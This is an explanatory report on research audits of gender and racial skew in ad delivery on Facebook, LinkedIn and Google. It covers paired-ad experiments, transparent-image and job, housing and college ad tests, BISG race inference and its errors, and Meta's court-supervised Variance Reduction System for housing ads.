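The study audited ads in pairs that had the same target audience, timing, budget and bidding strategy, and differed only in content. Heavy bidding for women by other advertisers, or many women being offline, could still skew the gender split among the people who saw each ad, so the researchers compared the two ads with each other rather than with an even split.

For many tests, the researchers built audiences from lists of a million random phone numbers. Facebook matched each list to about 220,000 users. The researchers ran most ads for about six hours on a budget of $20 a day, with Facebook set to seek clicks. They counted how many people each ad reached rather than how many times it was shown.

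Facebook told advertisers the gender, age and location of the people who saw an ad, but not their race. To get around this, the researchers used North Carolina's voter records, which are public and include race. They uploaded lists on which all the voters from a given region were of the same race:

| Audience | Raleigh–Durham and Wilmington | Charlotte, Greensboro and two other regions |
|---|---|---|
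| A | 400,000 white voters | 400,000 Black voters |
| B | 400,000 Black voters | 400,000 white voters |
| C | 900,002 white voters | 892,097 Black voters |

A person who saw an ad aimed at audience A was almost certainly white if the ad appeared in Raleigh and almost certainly Black if it appeared in Charlotte. About 10% of the people reached were outside the chosen regions, perhaps because they had moved or were travelling, and the researchers could not infer their race. At Facebook's request, the researchers later labelled their racial figures as estimates.

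One weakness of this method is that people in different places may like different ads. If an ad appeals more to people in Charlotte than in Raleigh, it will look more popular with Black users when shown to audience A and with white users when shown to audience B. Running the ad to both audiences and combining the results largely removes the problem.

### The effect of the picture

The first pair of ads promoted bodybuilding and cosmetics, and neither was targeted by gender. The bodybuilding ad's audience was more than 75% men on average, and over 80% in some runs, while the cosmetics ad's audience was more than 90% women.

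To find out which part of the ads affected who saw them, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues removed the text and headline and replaced the picture with a blank one, leaving little more than a link to a bodybuilding or cosmetics website. Men made up 48% of the audience for the bodybuilding ad and 40% for the cosmetics ad. Restoring the text and headline made little difference, but restoring the picture changed those shares to 91% and 5%.

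The researchers also swapped the two ads' pictures. The bodybuilding ad with a cosmetics picture went mainly to women, and the cosmetics ad with a bodybuilding picture came closest to an even split between men and women.

The audiences differed from the start of each campaign, before many people could have responded. In another test, the researchers swapped the pictures after the ads had run for six and a half hours. Within an hour the proportions of men and women had reversed, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly. Facebook's system seemed to be reacting to the new picture itself.

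### Pictures that people could not see

The researchers suspected that software was classifying the pictures. To test this, they needed pictures that a program could read but a person could not see. Some image formats store a transparency value for each pixel as well as its colour. They chose five pictures likely to interest men and five likely to interest women, by common stereotypes, and made a copy of each that was 98% transparent. On a white background the copies looked like blank squares, but the files still contained the original image data. Facebook refused completely transparent copies because it treated them as duplicates.

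The team then had to make sure users would see only a white square. When an advertiser asked for clicks, Facebook adjusted the contrast and made the pictures visible again. It did not do so when the advertiser asked to reach as many people as possible, so the researchers chose that objective. They also sent the ads to themselves and confirmed that the squares looked white on a computer and in the mobile app.

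The researchers ran 25 ads at the same time: ten with visible pictures, ten with transparent ones and five with truly blank ones. All had the same headline, text and link. In the audiences built from phone numbers, men made up about 43% of the people reached by ads with "masculine" pictures and 39% of those reached by ads with "feminine" pictures. When the researchers repeated the test with all American users as the audience, the figures were 58% and 44%. In both tests, the transparent pictures produced about the same results as the visible ones.

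The squares looked identical to people, so differences in how people responded cannot explain the gap. Competition cannot explain it either, because all the ads faced the same rivals. The best explanation is that Facebook's software classified each picture and predicted who would find it relevant before anyone had responded. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues could not tell how the classifier worked. It might have read the original image data or detected faint traces in the nearly white square.

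In *Algorithm or Creative?*, Pal and Susarla (2026) applied the same idea to text by running three versions of an ad in Facebook's feed. The first was generic. The second looked identical to users, but its data included a phrase aimed at women that only Meta's system could read. The third showed users the words "Women applicants encouraged". Women accounted for 34.5% of impressions for the first version, 36.6% for the second and 35.9% for the third.

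The women's share was therefore about 2.1 percentage points higher with the hidden phrase. The standard error, a measure of how much such an estimate tends to vary by chance, was 1.8 points, so the phrase may have had no effect. A parallel test with lower bids collected only about 1,600 impressions, too few to show whether it did. A small effect would fit the 2019 finding that text mattered much less than pictures.

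### How a small difference in predictions grows

A small difference between Facebook's predictions for men and women can make an ad's audience lopsided. Suppose an advertiser bids $10 for a click, and Facebook predicts that men have a 2.1% chance of clicking and women a 1.9% chance. Leaving out the quality score, the ad's total value is 0.21 for men and 0.19 for women. If the best rival ad always has a total value of 0.20, this ad wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman, so only men see it.

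In practice, the best rival varies from one auction to the next. Assume that men and women visit equally often, and that the best rival's total value is spread evenly over some range:

| Best rival's total value | Auctions won for men | Auctions won for women | Men in the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.20 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.18 to 0.22 | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| 0.10 to 0.30 | 55% | 45% | 55% |
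| 0 to 0.40 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 52.5% |

The small difference matters less when the rivals vary more. Predictions also vary within each group, and some women will have a higher predicted rate than most men.

A small budget can have the opposite effect, because the platform can spend it only on the people with the most favourable predictions. Even if predictions for men and women are similar on average, the people with the highest predictions may be mostly men. This may be why the transparent pictures made a bigger difference when the audience was the whole country. The researchers had expected a larger audience to give the system more people to choose from.

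### Jobs and homes

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues then advertised eleven kinds of work, from lumberjack and janitor to doctor and artificial intelligence developer. Each ad linked to real vacancies. For each job they made five versions of the ad, showing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman or no people. They ran all the ads for 24 hours, targeting audience C.

In the most extreme cases, the audience for ads for lumber jobs was 90% men and 72% white, the audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% women, and the audience for taxi driver ads was 75% Black. The combined audience for the janitor ads was more than 65% women and more than 75% Black. If Facebook had ignored the ads' content, all eleven jobs should have had similar audiences. Most of the differences among the 55 pairs of jobs were statistically significant, even with a stricter threshold to account for the number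 of comparisons.

The results for race are less certain than those for gender. In audience C, all the white voters lived in one set of regions and all the Black voters in another. If taxi jobs appealed more to people in Charlotte than in Raleigh, regardless of race, the taxi ads would have seemed to favour Black users. Facebook reported gender directly, so the gender results do not have this problem.

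For housing, the team ran each ad to both audience A and audience B, which largely controls for regional differences. The ads offered cheap or luxury homes to rent or buy. An estimated 27% of the people who saw ads for luxury rentals were white, compared with 49% for ads for cheap houses to buy. The gender split varied little between ads.

The researchers also ran a generic ad that linked to Google, and its audience was about as heavily Black, so an audience that is 73% Black is not by itself clear evidence of skew. Black voters on the lists may have been more likely to use Facebook, or cheaper to reach. The ads for cheap houses, however, reached many more white users than the generic ad did. The researchers could not tell which features of the housing ads caused the differences. The pattern also doesn't match an obvious stereotype, since Black users made up a larger share of the audience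 for luxury rentals than for cheap houses.

### The people in the picture

The 2019 job ads left it unclear whether the person pictured affects who sees an ad. *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization* (Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 100 stock photos of people of different ages, sexes and races. Each photo appeared in the same ad for a guide to careers in project management. To infer viewers' race from their state, the study targeted voters of one race in Florida and another in North Carolina, then ran every ad again with the races reversed. Because the study used whole states as its regions, less than 1% of impressions fell outside them.

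Ads with photos of Black people reached audiences that were 74% Black on average, compared with 56% for ads with photos of white people. But Facebook did not always show people ads picturing others like themselves. Photos of children went mostly to women, and photos of teenage girls went mostly to men. Men over 55 received a disproportionate number of the ads showing younger women.

Stock photos also differ in clothing, lighting and background. To control for these, Kaplan and colleagues used StyleGAN 2, an AI image generator, to create five faces and then 20 versions of each, varying only the apparent age, sex and race. The control was imperfect. Making a face look more female, for instance, also tended to give it a bigger smile. Still, the effect of race was similar to that in the stock photos:

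| Pictures | Audience | Increase in Black share of audience when the person pictured was Black |
|---|---|---|
| Stock photos | All adults | 18 points |
| Stock photos | Adults up to about 45 | 25 points |
| AI-generated faces | Adults up to about 45 | 23 points |
| AI-generated faces in job ads | All adults | 11 points |

The tests ran at different times, so the exact effect sizes are not comparable. For the job ads, the researchers placed generated faces on pictures of the same eleven kinds of work as in 2019. A lumber ad's audience was 55% Black when it showed a Black man and 28% Black when it showed a white man. The sex of the person pictured had no consistent effect. The kind of job still made a large difference, and janitor ads went disproportionately to Black women. This design reversed the races between the states, so it gives better evidence than audience C that ads for different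 jobs reach audiences with different racial makeups.

An employer who wants more Black applicants cannot target a job ad by race, but can influence who sees it by choosing whom to picture. An employer who always pictures white men may therefore reach fewer Black people without knowing it.

Even cropping the photo in an ad can change who sees the ad. In *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising*, Sehgal and Svirsky (2024) ran Instagram ads for wedding photographers with pictures of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned couples. They used each picture both whole and cropped more tightly around the couple. Women made up 84% of the audience for the whole pictures of lighter-skinned couples, but 39% for the cropped versions. For darker-skinned couples, the share fell from 80% to 53%.

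Viewers liked the whole pictures of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned couples at almost the same rate, about 18%. For the cropped pictures, the rates were 31% for lighter-skinned couples and 24% for darker-skinned ones. When Sehgal and Svirsky gave the pictures a shared budget and let Meta's automated tool divide it, about 64% of the money went to pictures of lighter-skinned people. The tool favours ads that get more engagement, so it turned viewers' preferences into a larger difference in spending.

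Advertisers can now use image generators to make the pictures in their ads. *The Face of Persuasion* (2025) examined the apparent race and gender of people in existing ads and in images that three generators made from advertising messages. It did not study who sees the ads. If Facebook still responds to faces as it did in 2022, a generator that usually draws one kind of person would also affect who sees the ad.

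*One Size, Many Fits* (2026) describes a system for an e-commerce platform that learns from clicks and generates different images of the same product to suit different groups' preferences. Engagement can then shape the ad itself as well as who sees it. Such a system would also make a paired-ad audit harder, because the auditor would need to know which image each group saw.

### How far the results extend

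The 2019 study used a small number of ads on one platform, and many of them were deliberately stereotypical. Two ads for office jobs might have reached much more similar audiences than the ads for lumberjacks and cashiers did. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues warned that other companies' lumber ads might reach different people. Meta has since introduced a system to reduce skew in housing ads and, as Imana and colleagues note, voluntarily extended it to job and credit ads.

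There is stronger evidence that Meta's system often shows different versions of a campaign to different audiences. In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) examined 181,890 tests in which advertisers compared versions of a campaign. Four of the five authors worked for Meta, at least part-time, which gave them access to data that outside auditors lack. The study compared the versions' audiences on traits such as age and gender, and on numbers that Meta's ad system uses to represent its data about a person. In 22% of these comparisons, the difference was above a common threshold for a meaningful gap.

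Burtch and colleagues describe this as intentional, because advertisers want to know how each version will perform with the audience Meta would find for it. They also found that much of the difference depended on campaign settings. For example, if Meta can decide whether an ad appears on Facebook or Instagram, two ads may reach different users. They found no evidence that audiences differed in the tests with fully matched settings. However, there were only 20 such tests, and their ads may have been much alike, so they do not show that a lumber ad and a cashier ad would reach the same people.

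Researchers can also look beyond a few test ads by recording the ads that ordinary users see. *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023) did this and found that, even when advertisers had left the targeting at its broadest setting, Facebook's delivery skewed some kinds of ads, with scams going disproportionately to Hispanic users. This evidence covers real advertisers, but without paired ads it is harder to separate the effects of Facebook's predictions from those of competition.

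Another possible argument is that the skew is real but simply reflects what people want to see. This is persuasive for some ads, such as those in the 2019 study for lists of the year's best albums, where it is hard to see who was harmed. The audience was 80% white for the country music list, 13% for hip-hop and 45% for a general list.

The predictions also seem good at finding interested people. In the wedding-photography study, about 22% of viewers liked the ads. In a second version of the experiment, Sehgal and Svirsky ran so many ads at once that Meta warned it could not optimise their audiences, and the figure fell to 12%.

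The argument is weaker for jobs. Even if men are more interested in forestry on average, some women want to work in it, and a system that relies on the average may never show them the ad. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues point out that people can see the ads aimed at another group by buying that group's newspaper or watching its television programmes, but Facebook users have no easy way to find out which ads they are missing.

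Clicks are also an imperfect measure of interest in a job. In the 2022 experiment, changing the face in an ad changed its audience, although the job stayed the same. People may well be more likely to click on an ad that shows someone like themselves, but those clicks are weak evidence of who wants the work and even weaker evidence of who is qualified for it. None of these experiments could rule out that the people who saw the lumber ads were better qualified to be lumberjacks.

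## Comparing ads for equivalent jobs and colleges

A platform that shows a lumber job mostly to men can argue that more men are qualified for it. This matters in the United States because employment law lets employers prefer qualified candidates, although it is unclear whether that law applies to platforms. Imana and colleagues expected platforms to use this defence. In February 2021 the researchers tested it with pairs of job ads. The two jobs in each pair had similar requirements, but women made up a larger share of the existing workforce in one than in the other.

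### Pairing the jobs

One pair of ads sought drivers for Domino's, a pizza chain, and Instacart, a grocery delivery service. The two jobs require about the same skills, so both ads should reach about the same proportion of women if only qualifications matter. If the platform's predictions reflect who already works for each company, the Domino's ad should reach more men.

| Job | Employer expected to skew male | Employer expected to skew female |
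|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers are women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff are women) | Netflix (35% of technical staff are women) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (women hold 17.9% of sales jobs at car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (women hold 62% of sales jobs in jewellery shops) |

Some of these figures are rough. The Domino's figure comes from a 2018 report on a British part of the business, although the ads ran in North Carolina. But the test does not depend on the exact make-up of each workforce. If ads for two jobs that require the same qualifications reach different audiences, qualifications cannot explain the difference.

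The ads used neutral wording and linked to real vacancies, and each had a budget of $50. The researchers ran every pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn, each time with a different audience drawn from North Carolina's voter records. Facebook reported viewers' gender, but LinkedIn reported only their counties, so the researchers inferred gender from location, much as the 2019 Facebook study had inferred race.

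### Testing whether a gap is more than chance

Two ads rarely reach audiences with exactly the same proportion of women, even if the platform treats the ads identically. The researchers therefore used a two-proportion test, which compares the observed gap with the gap that chance would typically produce.

Suppose women account for 55% of one ad's impressions and 48% of the other's, with 1,000 impressions each. Together that is 1,030 impressions out of 2,000, a pooled share of 0.515. The standard error of the gap is:

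**√(0.515 × 0.485 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.022**

Dividing the gap of 0.07 by the unrounded standard error gives a Z-score of about 3.1. The researchers treated anything above 1.96 as significant, a level that chance alone would exceed about one time in twenty. With only 100 impressions per ad, the same percentages would give a Z-score of about 1.0, which would not be significant.

The test assumes that impressions are independent, which isn't quite true if some people see an ad more than once. If everyone in the example saw the ad twice, the 1,000 impressions would represent only 500 people, and the Z-score would drop to 2.2.

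### Facebook and the advertiser's objective

Imana and colleagues first ran the Facebook tests with the conversion objective, under which the platform looks for people likely to take an action such as applying for the job. They then repeated the tests with the reach objective, under which the platform tries to show the ad to as many people as possible. The table gives the range of their Z-scores across the three runs. The gaps are approximate and were calculated from the Z-scores and the number of impressions.

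| Job | Facebook, conversions | Facebook, reach | LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | 14.3 to 15.7 (gap of 21–23 points) | 1.1 to 7.4 (1–5 points) | 0.5 to 1.6 |
| Software engineer | 12.5 to 19.2 (12–17 points) | 3.5 to 5.9 (2–3 points) | 0.2 to 1.9 |
| Sales associate | 11.2 to 22.8 (20–39 points) | 1.8 to 14.4 (2–8 points) | 1.5 to 2.2 |

With the conversion objective, all nine Facebook tests showed a significant skew in the expected direction. Repeated views are very unlikely to explain this, because even the lowest Z-score, 11.2, would stay above the significance threshold of 1.96 unless each person had seen the ad more than 30 times.

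The driver ads are the best evidence against the qualification defence. Piotr Sapieżyński, who worked on the 2019 Facebook study but not this one, said in MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021) that some people could argue that selling cars and selling jewellery take different qualifications. But he considered the differences between delivering pizza and delivering groceries negligible. The software engineer ads are open to the same objection as the sales ads, since Nvidia and Netflix may want different kinds of engineer.

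Women on Facebook may have been more likely to respond to Instacart's ad than to Domino's, and the test does not rule this out. A Facebook spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that the company's system is meant to show people the ads that will interest them most. Imana and colleagues argue that predicted engagement is not a qualification, so the resulting skew may be unlawful even if it brings in more clicks.

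Seven of the nine reach tests also showed a significant skew, but the gaps were much smaller. For the driver ads, they shrank from more than 20 points to 5 or less. The reach ads had far more impressions, so the test could detect small gaps that it would have missed in the conversion runs.

When an advertiser asks for conversions, the platform can deny responsibility for the skew by saying that it is only carrying out the request. That argument is weaker when the advertiser asks for reach, and Imana and colleagues attribute the remaining skew to Facebook's own choices. But the results also suggest that an employer could remove most of the gap by choosing a different objective, although it might then receive fewer applications.

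Korolova, one of the researchers, said she had noticed no change in how Facebook delivered ads between the 2019 study and this one. Facebook said it had taken "meaningful steps" against discrimination in ads and had teams working on fairness.

### What the LinkedIn result can rule out

Only one of the nine LinkedIn tests crossed the threshold, with a Z-score of 2.15 for the sales jobs. With nine tests, there is more than a one-in-three chance that at least one would do so by luck. The direction of that skew is also unclear. The paper calls it the opposite of what the researchers expected, but describes more women seeing the jewellery ad, which is what they had expected.

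This does not prove that LinkedIn's delivery was free of skew. The LinkedIn ads had fewer impressions, and the researchers could not use all of them because LinkedIn does not report counties where an ad has two or fewer viewers. This removed between 31% and 44% of the impressions in the runs for which the researchers published a breakdown.

In one of the driver tests, women made up 49% of the identifiable impressions for Domino's and 54% for Instacart. That gap is in the expected direction, but with only 474 and 426 identifiable impressions, it needed to be about 6.5 points to be significant. The test would probably have detected a gap as large as Facebook's, but it could easily have missed one as small as those in Facebook's reach tests.

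The hidden counties might also have differed from the others, although the researchers assumed they did not. The study did not test whether LinkedIn skews ads for other jobs, in other places, or by race or age.

On Google's display network, which places ads on websites and apps, an employer who keeps the default settings may reach mostly men because of where the ads appear. *Auditing Google Ad Delivery Optimization for Gender-Based Discrimination in Job Advertisements* (Wu, 2025), a Princeton student thesis, reports 61 experiments on the network. Under the default settings, the audience was consistently about 63% men, but it was 50% men when the ads appeared only on YouTube's website. Changing the gender implied by the ad's picture had no consistent effect.

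### Ads for colleges

Meta's system for reducing skew in housing, job and credit ads did not cover education. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) adapted the job audit to test whether Meta's delivery of college ads differed by race.

A study of college ads on Meta paired for-profit colleges with public ones. Black students make up 25% of enrolment at American for-profit colleges and 14% at public colleges. For-profit colleges have also historically aimed their recruitment at racial minorities. Meta's predictions could therefore link these colleges with Black users even when an advertiser targets everyone equally.

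| For-profit college | Black students | Public college | Black students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer University | 79% | Colorado State University | 7% |
| American InterContinental University | 29% | Fort Hays State University | 2% |
| Monroe College | 42% | Arizona State University | 7% |

The researchers chose colleges that offered part-time online degrees and accepted at least about half of their applicants, which made location and academic qualifications less likely to explain a difference. The ads ran between April 2023 and April 2024, and each audience contained 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters from North Carolina. As in the 2019 Facebook study, the researchers inferred viewers' race from their region, then repeated each test with the regions reversed.

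The first ads used the same headline for every college, with a picture of its campus or logo. In all six tests, Black users made up a larger share of the audience for the for-profit college's ad. The difference was significant in five tests but not in one of the two that compared American InterContinental with Fort Hays State.

The researchers then used realistic ads based on the colleges' own. The for-profit colleges' ads more often showed Black faces and the public colleges' more often showed white faces, so the researchers picked examples that followed this pattern. The gap was larger for all three pairs and significant in each. For Strayer and Colorado State, it grew from 7 points in one of the neutral tests to 11 points with the realistic ads. The colleges' choice of pictures probably caused some of that increase.

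A further test covered DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser, three private universities whose marketing or recruitment had previously drawn legal scrutiny. Black users made up a larger share of the audience for all three universities' ads than for the public colleges' ads, and two of the differences were statistically significant. The audience for DeVry's ad was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State's.

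Even with paired ads, it is hard to separate the effect of race from that of familiarity with a college's name or family ties to it. To limit both, the study used non-elite colleges and ran the ads in a state where none of them had its main campus, but two colleges are still less interchangeable than two delivery jobs.

### A different kind of harm

Women who aren't shown an ad for a good driving job lose a chance to apply, whereas an ad for a costly college with poor results can harm the people who see it by persuading them to enrol. Imana and colleagues cite research in which students at for-profit colleges had lower earnings, lower employment and more loan defaults than comparable students elsewhere. They also cite a warning that these debts and poor outcomes are a particular risk for Black students.

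The two harms need different remedies. Showing a job ad equally to men and women gives more women a chance at the work, but showing a bad college's ad equally to Black and white users may only spread the risk to more white students. Warning applicants about the college or improving what it offers would be more useful.

The audit may have found both harms. A paired test measures the gap between two ads' audiences but doesn't show which ad's delivery caused it. Meta might have shown DeVry's ad to unusually many Black users, or Colorado State's ad to unusually few. In the second case, Meta would have withheld a better opportunity from Black users, much as in the job audit.

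The study did not measure how many people enrolled. For-profit colleges have poor results on average, but some may still be reasonable choices for some students. Keiser has been a non-profit since 2011.

### Finding out who saw an ad

All these audits depend on knowing the viewers' sex or race. Voter files are a good source because people usually report their own details. However, only a few states include race, and the files omit people who have not registered to vote. LinkedIn and Meta have asked some users to report such details for internal studies, but outside auditors cannot use those answers.

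Advertisers often rely on the platform's labels for users. Google, for example, labels users male, female or unknown. Corpus and Koenecke point out that the unknown group is not a random sample, because people who leave few traces online are more likely to be poor and the labels do not fit people with non-binary identities. If an auditor drops the unknown users, the result may not hold for everyone who saw the ad. Labels from data brokers are not an easy replacement, since earlier studies found some of them less accurate than a coin flip.

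Auditors can also estimate race from a person's surname and address, usually with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). This method starts with the racial make-up of people who have the surname and adjusts it for where the person lives. Suppose 40% of people with a surname are Black and 60% are white, and Black Americans are three times as likely as white Americans to live in a particular neighbourhood. The odds that someone there with that surname is Black are 0.4 × 3 to 0.6 × 1, or 2 to 1, which is a probability of about 67%.

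BISG's estimates of race are often wrong for individuals. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) tested the method on 100,000 North Carolina voters, assigning a race whenever its probability passed 50%. Of the people labelled Black, 47% were white and 3% belonged to other groups. Of those labelled white, 14% were Black and 3% belonged to other groups.

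### How wrong labels hide a skew

An invented example, using error rates close to these, shows the effect on an audit. A platform shows a job ad to 6% of the Black people in its audience and 8% of everyone else. It shows a comparison ad to 7% of each group. The auditor targets 15,000 people from each of two groups:

| | Correct labels | BISG labels |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers of the job ad labelled Black | 900 | 1,050 |
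| Viewers of the job ad labelled white | 1,200 | 1,158 |
| Black share, job ad | 42.9% | 47.6% |
| Black share, comparison ad | 50% | 50% |
| Gap | 7.1 points | 2.4 points |
| Z-score | 4.6 | 1.6 |

With BISG, half of the group labelled Black is not Black, so the rates at which the ad reaches the two labelled groups differ by about two thirds less. The Z-score falls just below 1.64, the threshold for the one-sided test (for skew in only one direction) that this paper and the education audit used. The auditor would therefore report no significant skew.

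Imana and colleagues prove that labelling errors can shrink a real skew but cannot make a fair system look skewed on average, assuming that delivery depends on people's true race and that errors affect both ads equally. In practice, people whose race BISG gets wrong may behave differently from those it gets right, and the errors could then distort results in other ways. The paper cites a study of Uber users in which inferred race made some disparities look too small and others too large, although inferred race could still help identify which group was worse off.

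### Correcting for the errors

If auditors know how often the labels are wrong, they can calculate the ad's delivery rate for each racial group. In the example, the ad reached 7% of the people labelled Black, half of whom are actually Black, and 7.72% of the people labelled white, 14% of whom are actually Black. The only delivery rates that fit both figures are 6% for Black people and 8% for everyone else.

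The paper's method uses the same logic. Most earlier corrections need a probability for each person who saw the ad, but platforms give advertisers only totals. This method needs only those totals and the error rates, which auditors can estimate from people whose race they know. Those people should come from the same area as the audit, because error rates vary by area.

Imana and colleagues tested the method only in simulations, where it detected skews that the uncorrected test missed. With an audience of 10,000, for example, the uncorrected test missed cases where the platform showed the ad to Black people at a rate 8% to 26% below the fair rate.

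However, when the correction enlarges a gap of 2.4 points to about 7, it also enlarges any random error in that gap. The researchers ran the ordinary significance test on the corrected numbers as if they had observed them, so the test is likely to indicate skew too often. They acknowledge that their method does not account for uncertainty in the error rates.

A larger audience gives more reliable evidence but costs more. Auditors can also use only the race labels that are more likely to be correct. Raising BISG's threshold from 50% to 70% reduced the share of white people among those labelled Black from 47% to 38%, but a higher threshold also excludes people whose names and addresses are less distinctive. Meta has used BISG with a 50% threshold to estimate race when checking its ads for skew, so similar errors could affect its figures.

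### Access to the platforms' data

Outside audits are slow and expensive. The 2021 job audit took months of preparation and nearly $5,000 in ads, and an earlier study of political ads cost up to $13,000. Some of this effort went into working around missing data. Imana and colleagues suggested that platforms give auditors more detailed figures and protect users with differential privacy, a technique that adds carefully measured random noise so that the results reveal very little about any one person. Auditors could account for that noise in their calculations more easily than they can account for the small counties LinkedIn hides.

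They also considered discounts on test ads and special access for auditors, but warned that advertisers might pose as auditors to get them. An audit that needs a company's cooperation may also be less independent. In their education study, the researchers favoured a standard interface, with privacy protections, that would let outsiders examine the outputs of a platform's algorithms as well as its public data. Auditors could then check predictions directly instead of inferring them from who saw an ad.

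The European Union's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers apply to a national regulator for unpublished data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU, which can include discrimination, and they may ask for data on how advertising and recommendation systems work. Platforms can ask the regulator to change a request if it would expose trade secrets or create a security risk. The detailed rules for these requests took effect on 29 October 2025.

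Internal data could show, for instance, whether a platform predicted different click rates for men and women. But the right to data doesn't include a right to run experiments, and without experiments researchers may struggle to separate the effect of an ad's content from everything else that affects who sees it. The Act also requires the largest platforms to pay for independent audits every year, such as KPMG's 2024 report on TikTok, cited in *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026).

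An official reviewer can also depend heavily on the company it is reviewing. After Meta's 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, the outside firm that checked Meta's compliance used totals that Meta supplied and ran no test ads of its own. Imana and colleagues argue that running test ads would make such reviews more independent.

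## United States v. Meta and the system built to reduce skew in housing ads

In March 2019, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) began a case against Facebook that ended in a settlement changing how Meta's ad auction works. Meta agreed to build a system that keeps the mix of people who see each housing ad close to the mix the advertiser targeted, and to run it under a federal court's supervision until 27 June 2026.

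### From the charge to the settlement

HUD referred the case to the Justice Department, which sued Meta in New York on 21 June 2022 and filed a proposed settlement the same day. Judge John Koeltl approved it within a week. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the suit was the federal government's first against algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing and in housing ads.

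The government alleged that Meta had encouraged advertisers to include or exclude people by traits such as race and sex, used those traits to build "lookalike" audiences, and used them to decide who within an audience would see each ad. Meta had already removed many targeting options under a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, so the third allegation, about ad delivery, was the newest part of the case.

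The Justice Department (2022) told the court that the agreement was neither an admission by Meta nor a finding of liability. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, a trivial sum for a company of its size but the most the Act allowed at the time, according to the Justice Department's page on the case.

Meta also stopped offering Special Ad Audiences for housing ads. This tool, which Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) describes as an early attempt at fairness, found people who behaved like an advertiser's existing customers, without considering their age, gender or ZIP code. But behaviour can indicate those traits, and Imana and colleagues cite an outside audit that found the resulting audiences were still demographically biased.

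Meta has since tried to remove information about protected traits from the models that deliver housing, job and credit ads. The company acknowledges that this may not be enough, because people's interests can reflect past injustice. Its new system therefore tries to reduce skew in who sees an ad, whatever the cause. In principle, that includes skew caused by rival advertisers' bids.

The settlement left the two sides to agree on how small the gap had to be, and it would have expired at the end of 2022 if they had not. On 9 January 2023, after a short extension, the Justice Department (2023) told the court that they had agreed on targets, and Meta announced that the system was running for housing ads in the United States.

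### How the system measures a gap

Meta calls the system the Variance Reduction System (VRS). "Variance" here means the gap between the people who could have seen an ad and the people who did, rather than how spread out a set of numbers is, its usual meaning in statistics.

The eligible audience consists of users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Meta takes a sample of these users, usually about 6,000, and counts the ads they saw:

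**Eligible ratio for a group = ad impressions the group received from all advertisers in the past 30 days ÷ ad impressions the whole eligible audience received**

Suppose an audience contains 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and in the past month each man saw 300 ads and each woman saw 200. Men received 300,000 of the 500,000 impressions, so the eligible ratio is 60% men and 40% women. An ad with 60% of its impressions among men would count as perfectly balanced. The VRS therefore corrects only the skew beyond what results from some people using the platform more than others.

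Once the ad is running, the VRS regularly measures who has seen it:

**Delivery ratio for a group = the ad's impressions among that group ÷ all the ad's impressions**

It then compares the two ratios for every group:

**Variance = ½ × the sum of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio| over all groups**

If men receive 40% of an ad's impressions and women 60%, and the eligible ratio is 50% each, the variance is:

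**½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1**

The resulting variance, 10%, is the smallest share of impressions that would have to move from women to men to match the baseline. Halving the sum avoids counting those impressions twice, once as an excess among women and once as a shortage among men. The court filing calls this measure the earth mover's distance, a name that compares moving impressions to moving soil.

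Meta calculates a separate variance for race, with four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and everyone else. It estimates race with BISG, which uses surnames and addresses.

A 10% variance can be serious for a small group. If Black users account for 12% of eligible impressions but only 2% of an ad's impressions, and white users receive the difference, the variance is 10%, but Black users have lost five-sixths of their share.

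Measuring sex and race separately can also hide a gap. If an audience is made up equally of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and only the Black men and white women see an ad, each sex gets half the impressions and so does each race. Both variances are therefore zero, even though the ad has reached no Black women. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the advocacy group Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) criticises the VRS for missing such combinations. She also points out that it does not address traits such as disability and national origin, both of which were in the government's complaint.

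### How it changes a bid

When the variance is too high, the VRS raises or lowers the ad's bid for particular viewers. It does this through the pacing multiplier, a number the auction already used to keep campaigns from spending their budgets too quickly (Meta, 2023).

Suppose an advertiser bids $10 for a click. Meta predicts a 2% chance of a click from a certain woman and a 3% chance from a certain man. The ad has a quality score of 0.05, and the best rival ad has a total value of 0.29 for both viewers:

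| Viewer | Total value without the VRS | Multiplier | Adjusted bid | Total value with the VRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.25 (loses) | 1.25 | $12.50 | 0.30 (wins) |
| Man | 0.35 (wins) | 0.75 | $7.50 | 0.275 (loses) |

The multipliers are hypothetical, and advertisers cannot see the real ones. Meta still predicts that the man is more likely to click, but the VRS changes how much that prediction matters in the auction.

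The VRS receives the ad's latest variance figures and a set of numbers summarising the viewer, but not the viewer's sex or race. A model then raises or lowers the bid, depending on which is more likely to reduce the variance. Meta trained this model through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error directed at a set goal, before using it in live auctions. Meta adds random noise to the measurements to make it harder to work out anyone's sex or race. The numbers summarising each viewer must still be related to sex and race to some extent, or the VRS could not determine which bids to change.

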